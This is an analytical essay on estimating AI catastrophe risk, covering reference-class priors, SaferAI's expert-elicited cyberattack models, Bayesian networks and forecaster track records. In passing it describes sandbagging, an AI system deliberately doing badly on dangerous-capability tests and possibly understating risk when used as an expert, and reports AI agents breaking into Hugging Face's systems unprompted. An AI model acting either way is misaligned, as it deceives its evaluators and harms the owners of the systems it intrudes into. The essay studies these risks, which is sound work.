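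The resemblance is false because the two spreads describe different things. Each of the insurer's 9,461 rates belongs to a different driver, and the next customer is one more driver. The 22 forecasts, however, are all judgements about the same event, and the risk of catastrophe is not a random draw from them.

The average forecast depends on whom the institute recruited. It chose 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. If every skeptic had given the skeptics' opening median of 0.10%, and every concerned participant their group's 25%, the average would have been about 12.6%. With 20 skeptics and two concerned participants, it would have been about 2.4%. The "prior" would have changed by a factor of about five even though nothing about AI was different. An insurer's average also depends on which customers it chooses, but those are the customers it wants to know about.

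Surveying more people does not solve the problem. A thousand forecasts would show the distribution of expert opinion very precisely, but if most of the experts had read the same few arguments, a mistake in those arguments would still affect nearly all of the forecasts.

Opinions can still serve as evidence about the risk, but only if the analyst has a likelihood ratio for those opinions. The analyst can estimate that ratio from past forecasts and outcomes when similar questions have resolved many times. For existential catastrophe, the analyst has to rely on judgement, as they would have in choosing the prior that the opinions were supposed to replace. Averaging experts' forecasts may still be a sensible way to choose a starting point, but the average is a group's subjective prior.

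## How AI risk estimates combine measured rates with judgement

Most published estimates of AI risk fall between pure judgement and empirical Bayes. They use measurements where possible, such as how many species died out after humans arrived or how often criminals attack small companies, and rely on judgement to connect those measurements to AI.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many AI-assisted attacks of a certain kind will succeed each year. Police records show ten attempts in the past year. Nobody has recorded how often such attempts succeed, so she asks an expert, who gives each attempt a 2% chance of success but thinks it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 10%. Her estimate is 10 × 2%, or 0.2 successes a year, with a range of 0.02 to 1. The probability of at least one success in a year is about 18%, but could be as low as 2% or as high as 65%. All of this uncertainty comes from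 the expert's range, because the analyst treats the ten attempts as exact.

Counting attempts more carefully would narrow the estimate only a little. If the ten attempts were independent, the long-run rate could plausibly lie between about 5 and 18 a year, nearly a 4-fold range, whereas the expert's range is 50-fold. If both are 95% intervals and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined range for the number of successes is about 63-fold. Learning the exact rate of attempts would reduce it to 50-fold, while narrowing the expert's range to 7-fold would reduce it to about 11-fold.

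### Reference classes for control and extinction

An analyst can try to estimate AI risk from past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, instead of relying on an expert's guess. Freitas-Groff does this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The resulting priors put the share of humanity's current resources that a superhuman AGI would control at 5% to 60%, with a mean of about 16% to 26%. The priors for human extinction by 2070 range from 0.01% to about 17%, with a mean of about 0.03% to 4%.

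The priors come from six groups of past events. These are the weighted arithmetic means for a 50-year period:

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | not estimated |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 30.5% |
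| Defective products | 2.3% | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% |

Freitas-Groff looked for classes of events that, judged beforehand, an AI catastrophe might plausibly have belonged to. Some seemed weak, but Freitas-Groff included them because other readers might find them useful. The weights started out equal, and Freitas-Groff then lowered them for estimates that largely repeated one another and adjusted them where one class seemed much more informative. New species got the most weight, followed by other extinction threats.

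The method of averaging alone changes the extinction estimate by a factor of more than 100. The 4% is an arithmetic mean and the 0.03% is a geometric mean of the same classes, which very small numbers pull down much further. The 16% and 26% for control are also an arithmetic and a geometric mean. At least one of the underlying figures must be wrong, because the 30.5% in the table is lower than the lowest of the estimates it averages, 34.3%, possibly because the weights don't add up to one. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and discourages treating it as the final word, which seems right.

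Deciding what to count within each reference class also takes judgement. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, which gives a prior of 50% if humans are the only comparable species. But Freitas-Groff also counts other intelligent animals, which have not caused extinctions. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. All three calculations use the same fossil record, but they differ in whether they treat a superhuman AGI as more like a human or more like a typical monkey, which can't be determined from fossils.

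Freitas-Groff lists earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening and starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. None caused extinction, so the estimate of extinction risk after n inventions is 0.5/(n + 1). A list of ten inventions gives 4.5% and a list of 80 gives 0.6%, so the estimate depends on judgements about which inventions to include, such as whether the printing press belongs on the list.

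Most of the figures for control are expected shares of resources, not probabilities. An expected share of 16% could mean that AI is certain to control 16% of resources, or that it has a 16% chance of controlling all of them. Control of a large share need not harm people, since governments have it and their citizens are still alive and often better off for it. Freitas-Groff also uses the probability that an invention transforms society as an estimate of the share, but acknowledges that this is a different way of thinking about it.

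Freitas-Groff expects the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of human control, to lie between the figures for extinction and for AI control. Whether it does depends on how much AI control counts as a catastrophe. If AI's expected share of resources is 16%, the probability that it controls all of them is at most 16%, but the probability that it controls at least half could be as high as 32%. Even with that much control, AI might use the resources in ways that people welcome.

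### Counting failures since 1956

Another example that Freitas-Groff mentions is Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, which estimates when AGI will arrive. Davidson modifies Laplace's rule of succession, under which a uniform prior gives the next trial a success probability of 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. The 50% it gives the first trial is absurd for the first year of research on a hard problem. In the modified rule, the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability f, and the probability after n failures is

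1 / (n + 1/f)

Setting f to 50% gives Laplace's rule, while 1% is equivalent to a Beta(1, 99) prior. The prior is "semi-informative" because it is based on how long people have been trying and how hard such problems usually are, but not on what current AI systems can do.

The forecaster also has to choose when the trials began. One candidate is 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field of AI its name. Another is 2012, when neural networks began to outperform other methods at recognising images. If each year is one trial and no existing system counts as AGI, the rule gives these probabilities of AGI in the next ten years:

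| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace's rule) | 12.3% | 40% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.93% | 0.98% |

The start date matters most when the first-trial probability is high, because the prior then has little weight. At 0.1%, the prior has the weight of 1,000 imaginary years of failure, so another 56 years hardly change the result. A forecaster who is unsure about the start date can avoid the problem by choosing a low first-trial probability, but only because that choice already determines the result.

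The choice of trial unit also matters because AI research has grown. In the earlier example, a uniform prior gave nearly the same answer whether trials were years, model releases or deployments, because the pace of releases and deployments stayed constant. If a trial is a fixed amount of research work, and the next ten years will contain as much work as all the years since 1956, Laplace's rule gives a probability of AGI in those ten years close to 50%, compared with 12.3% when trials are years. The forecaster has to judge whether progress depends more on time or on effort. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, she also needs the probability that AGI would cause one, which Davidson's rule doesn't address.

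### A ransomware attack in six steps

Risk models split a large judgement into many smaller ones. The research organisation SaferAI has published a detailed method for this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of the nine is a ransomware attack on a small company, which goes through the six steps as follows:

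1. The analysts choose an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Here a criminal group at the third of five levels of ability breaks in through software that faces the internet. It copies the company's data, encrypts it and demands a ransom.
2. They split the expected yearly loss into four factors: the number of groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They then split the probability of success into stages, such as getting in and gaining an administrator's powers.
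3. They estimate every factor for a baseline world, in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. They choose benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to represent what an AI system can do. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete tasks up to a given difficulty.
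6. The analysts fit probability distributions to the experts' answers and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times.

Much of the baseline in step 3 is judgement too. Murray and colleagues draw on threat reports, police data and case studies, and note that attackers publish very little and victims often keep quiet. An appendix to the methodology paper gives the evidence for some stages of a ransomware attack on small companies. The analysts put the most likely probability of successfully running malicious code on the victim's machines at 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%. Their evidence included one vendor's finding that 6% of its security alerts concerned suspicious scripts, and an estimate that about half of companies had a certain kind of detection software. Neither figure is a success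 rate, and the analysts warned that the "source material is weak".

They put the next stage, gaining administrator privileges, at 70% (25% to 90%) and collecting the victim's files at 90% (75% to 95%). Multiplying the three central values gives about 32%. The result is 4% with all three values at the bottom of their ranges and 77% with all three at the top.

To test whether expert review catches errors, the analysts secretly changed these three numbers before sending them to a reviewer. They raised the first from 50% to 85%, raised the second from 70% to 90% and cut the third from 90% to 25%. They had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that a review can catch a large mistake, at least when the reviewer is looking for one. It is weaker evidence that the original numbers were right, because the reviewer suggested 60% for the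 first stage and called the inflated second figure only "a little high".

Step 5 relies even more on judgement, because no data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a form of Delphi study in which experts give their first answers, discuss them as a group and then revise them. For each answer, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their level of confidence in the range. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and each benchmark has five levels of difficulty, so every expert had to provide 50 such estimates in each of two rounds.

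The simulation in step 6 doesn't add any information about the world. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, the analysts use a distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an expert's answers give a = $100,000, m = $500,000 and b = $5 million, the mean damage is about $1.2 million, more than twice the most likely value. If b were $10 million, the mean would be about $2 million, so a judgement about a worst case the expert has probably never seen can change the expected loss by more than two-thirds.

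### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected yearly loss was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than in the baseline. It was higher still when they had AI that could complete the hardest benchmark tasks. The largest increase from existing AI was for phishing by amateurs, since AI already helped write personalised emails and gather information about victims. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the scenarios.

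These results come almost entirely from a language model. Nine human experts worked on the attack on small companies. The estimates for the other eight scenarios came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues prompted to play five cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked the model's answers for implausible values.

AI lowered the expected loss in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because Claude thought current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, which is a reasonable view. But Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the long upper tail of a distribution lowers its mean, so the expected loss could fall even if Claude thought AI made no difference to a typical attack.

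The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. An expert's distance from the group's average was only weakly correlated with the width of the range they gave (0.38 across the nine experts, and as low as 0.08 for one of them). One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

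The benchmark scores are now a year old. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the Cybench tasks, and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face's real systems, so anyone using the risk model today should enter new scores first. The estimates for AI that completes the hardest tasks may already be more relevant. Once a system can do every task in a benchmark, the estimated risk stays the same however much AI improves. The analysts would then need harder benchmarks and a new round of expert judgements.

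### Networks for setting thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mixture of evidence and judgement to set thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions. Most of the thresholds that AI companies have published describe what a model can do. The paper proposes basing thresholds on the probability of harm, calculated with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows lead to each event from the events that affect it, together with the event's probability for each combination of their outcomes.

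A small Bayesian network for phishing could have two causes and one effect, which is whether an attack succeeds. Suppose there is a 60% probability that a new AI model writes convincing personalised emails, and a 70% probability that a company has a good email filter. The following table gives invented probabilities that the attack succeeds.

| | Good filter | No good filter |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing emails | 5% | 20% |
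| Unconvincing emails | 2% | 8% |

Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives 7.2%. If a test then shows that the model writes convincing emails, the probability rises to 9.5%. If 95% of companies install good filters in response, it falls to about 5.8%. If a regulator had set a threshold of 8%, the risk would cross it and then fall back below it. A threshold based only on the model's ability would not account for the filters.

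SaferAI's models also use Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. Each stage of an attack depends on the AI's benchmark score and on the success of the stage before it, which is enough to calculate an expected loss in dollars. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they give much less detail about how defenders might respond. A richer network can include defences, but somebody has to supply more probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poor at representing a contest in which attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.

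### Assumed independence and missing scenarios

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems compiled through a workshop of 22 experts, including researchers from both projects. One problem is that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which the paper calls "rarely justified". A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten parameters has 45.

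Ignoring a correlation between two inputs can make the estimate too low. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, ten groups each make one attempt a year, with a 2% chance of success. If it helps a lot, 40 groups each make one attempt a year, with an 8% chance. The expected number of successes a year is 0.2 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, which averages to 1.7. An analyst who multiplies the average number of groups by the average chance of success gets 25 × 5%, or 1.25, which is about a quarter too low.

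SaferAI's simulation avoids part of this error by taking all the factors in each draw from a single expert, so that a pessimistic expert stays pessimistic throughout. It still treats each expert's uncertainties as unrelated. In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a commenter asked whether attacks would increase sharply once they became very profitable, and whether defenders would respond to heavy losses. Someone replying for the project agreed, but doubted that asking experts for the total risk directly would work better, because experts often interpret even narrow questions differently.

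A model can also leave out a scenario that matters. The methodology paper combines possible attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 candidates, and SaferAI's cyber study modelled nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours attacks that were common in the past and could miss others, such as attacks by AI agents. They considered this acceptable over the next 12 months because new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal directing them, a kind of attack that none of the nine scenarios describes. The damage seems to have been limited, so Murray and colleagues' expectation may still hold in dollar terms.

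Bayesian networks can account for missing scenarios with a leak, the probability that the harm happens through a path the model doesn't contain. Suppose a model has two independent paths to an accident, with probabilities of 3% and 2%. The probability of an accident is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or 4.9%. Adding a leak of 5% raises it to 9.7%. SaferAI sets the leak to zero for simplicity. Zero is almost certainly too low, though any other value would also be a guess about paths the analysts haven't thought of.

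The workshop paper describes a framework for finding hazards more systematically by reviewing an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. This should uncover more scenarios, though Murray and colleagues worry that it produces too many to handle. The framework also assigns risks to broad bands instead of estimating precise probabilities, which may be as much precision as the evidence supports.

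Loss of control, the scenario behind many forecasts of extinction, is especially hard to fit into such a model because there is no baseline without AI against which to measure an increase. The methodology paper presents its approach as suitable for loss of control, but in the LessWrong discussion the project's representative described a "very different approach that is more qualitative in nature". The most detailed numerical models therefore cover crimes that already happen often, while estimates of the outcomes people fear most still depend on direct judgement.

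### When language models replace the experts

Using a language model as the expert can produce thousands of estimates, but it introduces circularity. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench to define the current level of AI in its risk models, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate how much an AI at that level would help criminals. If Claude misjudges what systems like itself can do outside a test, that error goes directly into the risk estimate.

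The checks on these estimates mostly compare one judgement with another. For the attack on small companies, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimated increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's. Murray and colleagues also found that Claude gave similar answers when they described the same AI's ability with two different benchmarks. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and they accept that two methods can agree and both be mistaken.

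The five expert personas have different instructions but share the same underlying model and training data, so they provide less independent evidence than five human experts would. Their answers also varied less than the human experts' did. If all five make the same mistake, averaging their answers won't remove it. Surveys of people who had read the same few arguments had this problem too, but each respondent also had some separate experience to draw on.

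A more worrying possibility is that an AI system deliberately does badly on a dangerous-capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can also fail to bring out a system's full ability. In both cases, every factor that depends on the benchmark score would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a model represented this possibility explicitly, its probability would matter more than any other parameter. If the same system also supplied the expert estimates, it could understate the risk a second time. Neither paper shows any sign that Claude did this, but the method has no independent way to detect it.

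### Where evaluation data can supply the prior

Real empirical Bayes is possible for AI evaluation results, which include many cases with both successes and failures. These results also have a natural hierarchy, because each attempt belongs to a task and a system.

A common model for such data, which researchers also use for school examinations, gives every system an ability and every task a difficulty:

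log-odds that system i completes task j = ability of i − difficulty of j

If a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of completing the task. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher. The abilities share one distribution and the difficulties share another, and the analyst estimates both from all the results together. This makes the estimate for a new system that has attempted only ten tasks more stable, because earlier systems' results already show how hard those tasks are. This approach would help with one weakness of SaferAI's method, which orders tasks by difficulty and assumes that a system can do everything up to a certain point, when real systems sometimes fail an easy task and complete a harder one. Murray and colleagues suggest a related approach for future work, in which several benchmarks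 together measure one underlying capability.

The analyst still has to decide which systems are exchangeable. Suppose a developer's last three systems completed 20%, 40% and 60% of a benchmark. A model that ignores their order will pull the estimate for the next system towards the average of 40%, whereas one that includes release dates will pull it towards 80%. Results from dozens of systems can show whether there is a trend, but not whether it will continue for a system trained in a new way.

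A hierarchical model can also show that an estimate is less certain than it looks. Suppose a tester tries ten types of attack on a safeguard, 100 times each, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If all the attempts are exchangeable, the estimated success rate is 2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. But if all 20 successes came from one type, that type works about 20% of the time and the others seem not to work at all. Treating the ten types as a sample from all possible types then gives a standard error of about two points, more than four times as large. An eleventh type would probably fail, but there may be roughly a one in ten chance that it works as well as the successful one.

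None of these models estimates the rate of catastrophes. According to the workshop paper, benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and are little help in estimating how likely people are to use it or what would follow. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* addresses the same gap between capability and harm. It notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might lead to harm, and builds one for worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, like WannaCry and NotPetya. Because only a few comparable worms are on record, its estimates have to rely on judgement as well.

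Some steps between a test result and a disaster could have their own empirical priors. Security companies see enough ransomware to estimate how attempts vary between criminal groups, or how losses vary between victims. They could do the same for how often intruders get from a company's office computers into the systems that run its machinery. Data are scarcer for the later steps. An analyst may know how often attackers reach a power station's controls, but have only a handful of cases in which they cut off the electricity and none in which a blackout led to a country's collapse.

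## Whether subjective estimates can be tested and used in policy

Most people who forecast AI catastrophe also predict nearer events, and the accuracy of those predictions is evidence of how good their judgement is.

The basic test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If a calibrated forecaster gives 200 events a 10% probability each, about 20 of them will happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A better forecaster says 90% on half of the mornings and 10% on the others, and it rains on about 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

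Scoring rules reward forecasters for telling cases apart as well as for calibration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25, while a calibrated one who says 90% or 10% averages 0.09. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it occurs.

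Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes q but reports p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it disappears when p equals q. For small probabilities the penalty is tiny. A forecaster who believes 0.1% but reports 1% expects to lose only 0.000081. That is a thousandth of the average score of 0.081 that superforecasters achieved on ForecastBench, a test of human and AI forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

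Calibration gives a subjective probability a kind of frequency interpretation. If a calibrated forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, she is placing it among statements of which about a tenth come true. But that is a frequency among all her 10% statements, which may be about elections, mergers and ceasefires, rather than among catastrophes. Suppose five of her 200 statements at 10% concern catastrophes with a real chance of 0.1%, and she is right about the chances of the other 195 events. On average, about 19.5 of the 200 events will happen instead of 20. That difference is too small to detect, even though she has overestimated the chance of each of the five catastrophes a hundredfold.

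### Why small probabilities are hard to test

Forecasters can be tested separately on improbable events. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% probability each, and none of them happens. If she was right, the probability of this result was 0.99^300, or about 5%. If each event had a 0.1% probability, the probability of this result was 0.999^300, or about 74%. The result therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by a likelihood ratio of about 15, which is useful evidence but not conclusive.

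The same record, in which none of the 300 events happened, barely separates a chance of 0.1% per event from 0.01%. The record would be 74% probable at 0.1% and 97% probable at 0.01%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Separating those two as well as 300 events separate 1% from 0.1% would take about 3,000 events. The events must also be independent. If all 300 would happen only if a single war broke out, and the war has a 1% chance, the probability that none happens is 99%, compared with 5% for independent events with the same 1% chance.

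In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the stronger claim that nobody can detect systematic overestimation of rare risks. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and another, G, who also knows it but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that F and G would each need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score.

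That goes too far, because in their example F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. Roughly 140,000 events would then be enough with the logarithmic score, and only about 1,400 of them would affect the comparison. A tester who asked only about rare events could skip the rest. Larger errors are easier to find, and 300 independent events would provide decent evidence against someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Even 300 is far more than the tournaments have produced.

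Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has reason to report the higher end. As they acknowledge in a note, a proper rule actually rewards reporting the mean of the range. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 1% should report about 0.5%. This is close to the top of the range on a logarithmic scale, but it is hardly a distortion, because it is also the right number for calculating an expected loss.

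A further problem is that nobody can score forecasts for 2100 in time. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method depends on forecasters having no easier way to predict one another than to work out the truth, but future participants could start from the tournament's medians, which the institute has published.

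### How forecasters have done on AI

The tournament gives the best test so far of people who also forecast existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 169 participants' forecasts from 2022 with the results. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions:

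| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts had given each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Together, these ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65 if the outcomes were independent, but the same improvements in language models lay behind all four. The evidence is probably closer in weight to that from one or two questions.

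Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Yet individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, which predicted no change or extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or improbable events that didn't happen. Predicting no change is accurate on questions about catastrophes as long as none occurs.

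Later forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low as well. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented there that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The forecast was clearly too low, but 15 problems are too few to show exactly how many years ahead of it AI was.

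A survey in April and May 2026 produced a similar miss. It asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The best system's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos on May 8, before the survey closed.

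Panelists do seem to learn from these surprises. The 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first wave and this one raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. Superforecasters' median date for an eight-hour horizon is now 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) questions whether shorter timelines in earlier surveys reflect real updating or an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Asking the same people repeatedly helps because it rules out changes in who is answering as an explanation for changes in the answers.

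The people who expected the most from AI made more accurate forecasts than those who expected less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic and nearly everyone else was too pessimistic. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best system had reached 94% by September. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) finds that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. In both pieces, forecasters are grading their own predictions, though they do list embarrassing misses.

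### From capabilities to catastrophe

If AI is advancing faster than forecasters expected, their estimates of risk should probably rise, but perhaps by less than the headlines suggest. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

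If one person held both of these estimates, considered only these two scenarios, and raised her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her overall estimate would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. Even certainty that progress would be rapid would raise it only to 10%. The skeptics and the concerned participants differed by a factor of 250 on existential catastrophe, so most of their disagreement must concern what powerful AI would do once it existed. Benchmark results provide little evidence about that. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, so underestimating capabilities didn't lead them to underestimate everything that depends on capabilities.

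The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 resolved questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the analysis could easily have missed a modest link. Still, forecasting accuracy is not currently a reason to prefer either the higher or the lower risk estimates.

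The results on the four AI questions don't show that AI specialists are better judges of extinction risk. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters both to fast AI progress and to extinction from AI, and expecting fast progress made them more accurate about AI between 2022 and 2025. But experts also expected more of climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, experts' median forecast was 60 times the amount actually captured and superforecasters' was 32 times. The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, but specialists may generally expect their own field to move fast.

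Superforecasters' skill has also been measured over much shorter periods. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. The year 2100 is about 90 times as far away. By July 2026 several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, so it doesn't show how reliable forecasts for 2100 are. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the comparison, but the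 limitation applies to humans and AI models alike.

Some questions that resolve sooner are more closely related to catastrophic risk. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Together these imply about a 31% chance by 2035. One such event would change the forecasters' scores only slightly, but a series of questions about harms of increasing size could show which forecasters understand how AI failures cause damage, and that would be better evidence about catastrophe than another benchmark score.

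### The argument for keeping the numbers out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the existing estimates are too unreliable to justify costly public policy. They start from the political principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricted the release of open AI models because of a risk estimate would therefore owe the companies and users harmed by the restriction an explanation that a sceptic could assess. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as research or to private companies using the results, and they don't claim that a unique event can't have a probability.

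In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction from AI. An inductive estimate relies on past cases, as a car insurer's does, but extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model of how the event would come about. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links an asteroid's size to the damage. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. The remaining option is a subjective estimate. A forecaster could defend one with a good track record, but nobody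 has a record of forecasting anything like extinction from AI.

The claim about reference classes is true, but it applies to more than AI. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and governments still have to judge how a particular move in a conflict would change the odds of their being used again. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, and no set of past cases gave an obvious answer. Its community forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 2022, and the invasion began on February 24. These forecasts were useful without a clean reference class, but evidence about Russian troops arrived every week and the question resolved within three months, while forecasts of extinction have neither advantage.

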